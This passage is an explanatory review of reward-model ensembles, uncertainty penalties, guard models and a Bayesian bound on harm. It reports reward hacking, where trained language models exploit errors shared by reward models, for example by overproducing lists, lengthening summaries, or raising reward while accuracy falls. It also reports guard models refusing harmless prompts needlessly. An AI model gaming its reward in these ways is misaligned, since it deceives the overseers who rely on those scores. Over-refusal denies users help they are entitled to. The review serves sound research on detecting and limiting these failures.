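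Coste and colleagues tested the rules using a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three ensemble rules improved the final score by about 30% over a single reward model. When they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training pairs, the gain was up to 75%, but the plain mean eventually led to worse answers, while the cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules still needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

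### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, replied that ensembles reduce the problem but don't remove it. Using real human preferences, they compared ensembles whose members started from the same pretrained model with more varied ensembles whose members each had their own pretraining run. On a summarising task, a larger reward model rated the summary chosen using a single reward model above the starting model's summary in 85.3% of cases. The figure rose to 87.3% with the first kind of ensemble and 90% with the second.

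Neither kind of ensemble could correct a mistaken preference that all its members had learned. During reinforcement learning with the more varied ensemble, the share of assistant answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a long list gets scores of 3.4, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.6, even though people would find it useless. Its mean is 3.5, its lowest score is 3.4 and its penalised score is just under 3.5, so it wins under every rule. The car's five networks made the same kind of mistake when they all scored the second obstacle as safe.

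Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly shared errors cancel the benefit of extra members. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error only as much as this number of independent models would:

**effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)**

In the tests, four models counted as about 1.5 independent models, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as only 1.8. The true counts may be somewhat higher, because errors were measured against another learned model, and noise in that reference looks like an error shared by all the models being tested.

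They also prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates an answer by 2 points, the answer gets the same scores as one that really is 2 points better. Finding the error takes outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a program that checks the answer.

Afrin and Shihab then compared the rules on 120 maths problems. For each problem, five reward models scored 32 answers from a small language model that was right only 3% of the time. Selecting by mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, and the lowest-score and penalised rules gave one for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The test therefore shows no clear benefit from the cautious rules, but it was too small to rule one out.

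A more varied panel does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of four language models, three of them from other developers. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then fell while the panel's reward kept rising. This experiment used no uncertainty penalty, so it tests averaging alone. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an averaged ensemble grows, independent errors disappear and the language model is optimised for whatever bias the members share.

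### Penalising unfamiliar answers directly

Yu and colleagues avoid relying on disagreement by adapting random network distillation. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. The table gives the accuracy of the answer chosen from 512 candidates.

| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
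|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The small network had seen only answers to GSM8K problems, yet the penalty also helped on the other two tests. On those tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, because the reward model's scores had become misleading. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, a wordy wrong answer that ignored the requested format fell from first place to 996th out of 1,000.

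Accuracy depended on the choice of features. On GSM8K, it was 81.0% when the small network predicted the reward model's features and 74.9% when it predicted the outputs of a random network, at the same penalty weight. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on reasoning problems. Unusual answers to those problems are often wrong, but a harmful answer can be written in ordinary prose.

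Another option is to calibrate the reward model's uncertainty on held-out data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use conformal calibration to put an interval around each score, and give answers with wide intervals less influence on training. They show why this is needed with an example of four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scored 8, but a long, repetitive one scored 20 and raised the average to 9. The training method rewards answers that score above the group's average, so it discouraged the good answer and strongly encouraged the repetitive one.

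The guarantee assumes that new answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers. Training breaks this assumption by changing the language model, especially where the reward is wrongly high. Recalibrating on fresh answers rated by humans would help, but each round needs more ratings.

### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

A guard model raises a false alarm when it refuses needlessly, and misses a hazard when it lets a harmful prompt or answer through. Both errors can become more common in languages the guard handles poorly. *AfriGuard* (2026), a set of safety tests in African languages, found that specialised guards did worse than general-purpose language models, with some refusing too much and others missing harm. It also warns that poor command of a language can make a model look better at refusing than it is.

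Guards can do well on some unfamiliar prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested a guard on XSTest, a benchmark outside its training data that includes harmless prompts with alarming words. The guard wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, in a service where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, it would refuse about 40 harmless prompts for every harmful one it received. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, since XSTest's harmless prompts were chosen to be easy to misread.

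A stricter threshold works best when a guard is less confident about the prompts it gets wrong. If a guard is 95% sure that a harmful prompt is safe, a threshold strict enough to block that prompt will also block many harmless ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared guards' confidence with their accuracy on benchmarks held out from training. The paper's own guard had the smallest average gap between the two, at about 9 percentage points. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards tested, but their confidence was less reliable, and Qwen3Guard made substantially more errors with over 90% confidence.

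Some apparent errors are disagreements about policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that guards' error rates varied between benchmarks partly because the benchmarks define "unsafe" differently. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which a developer can count as safe or unsafe. Counting it as unsafe matched one benchmark with a strict policy more closely. A margin for uncertainty cannot settle such cases, because more data would not show which policy is right.

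None of these results shows how many extra needless refusals a stricter threshold causes on unfamiliar prompts. A developer can measure this by plotting the error trade-off curve separately for each language or topic, because the same threshold may cause far more needless refusals in a language that is rare in the guard's training data.

### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) replace the ensemble with a large collection of theories about how the world works. Each theory predicts the chance that an action causes harm, and has a posterior probability based on its initial plausibility and how well it explains the data. Averaging the predictions can hide a danger that only a few theories predict, so they look for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

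It ranks the theories by posterior probability to decide which are plausible. It keeps a theory if that theory's probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. Here is an example with four theories.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Kept at α = 0.2 | Kept at α = 0.1 | Kept at α = 0.04 |
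|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 25% | 1% | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 10% | 20% | no | yes | yes |
| D | 5% | 90% | no | no | yes |
| **Bound** | | | **1%** | **20%** | **90%** |

The average prediction is 6.8%. Lowering α works like raising k, and here a modest change in α moves the bound from 1% to 90%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm stays within the bound at every step and for every action. The proof requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability (its probability before any data), so the collection must include the true theory from the start and give it a probability above zero. Five reward models have no such guarantee, so the lowest of their scores can still be too high.

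They also prove a simpler bound, which uses the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm (theory D in the example). The simpler bound requires independent data from an unchanging source and holds only after enough data, and the proof does not establish how much is enough.

The experiment used a simulated game instead of text. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a limit, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. With α close to 0, the filter rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. Explosions were common when α was close to 1, because the filter rarely rejected anything.

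The guarantee applies only at cautious settings of α. The game had 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so if each counts as a separate theory, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. Even with a filter that used the true theory, the agent often died when the filter allowed a 10% chance of harm per action, because 25 such actions carry a 93% chance of death. The game ended when the filter rejected every action, so the experiment did not include any harm from refusing.

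Bengio and colleagues list six open problems:

- **Overcaution:** limiting how far the bound exceeds the true risk, since a simple theory may fit all the data and still wrongly predict harm.
- **Posterior probabilities:** estimating them efficiently for a very large collection of theories.
- **Search:** finding the pessimistic theory fast enough to check each action.
- **Partial theories:** working with incomplete explanations, because a full theory of the world would be too large to use.
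- **Defining harm:** turning a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event with a probability.
- **Approximation errors:** correcting for mistakes in the network that estimates the bound, including loopholes that the agent has learned to exploit.

The last problem already affects reward models. Training a language model to get answers past a learned estimate of harm would push it towards answers whose risk the estimate understates.
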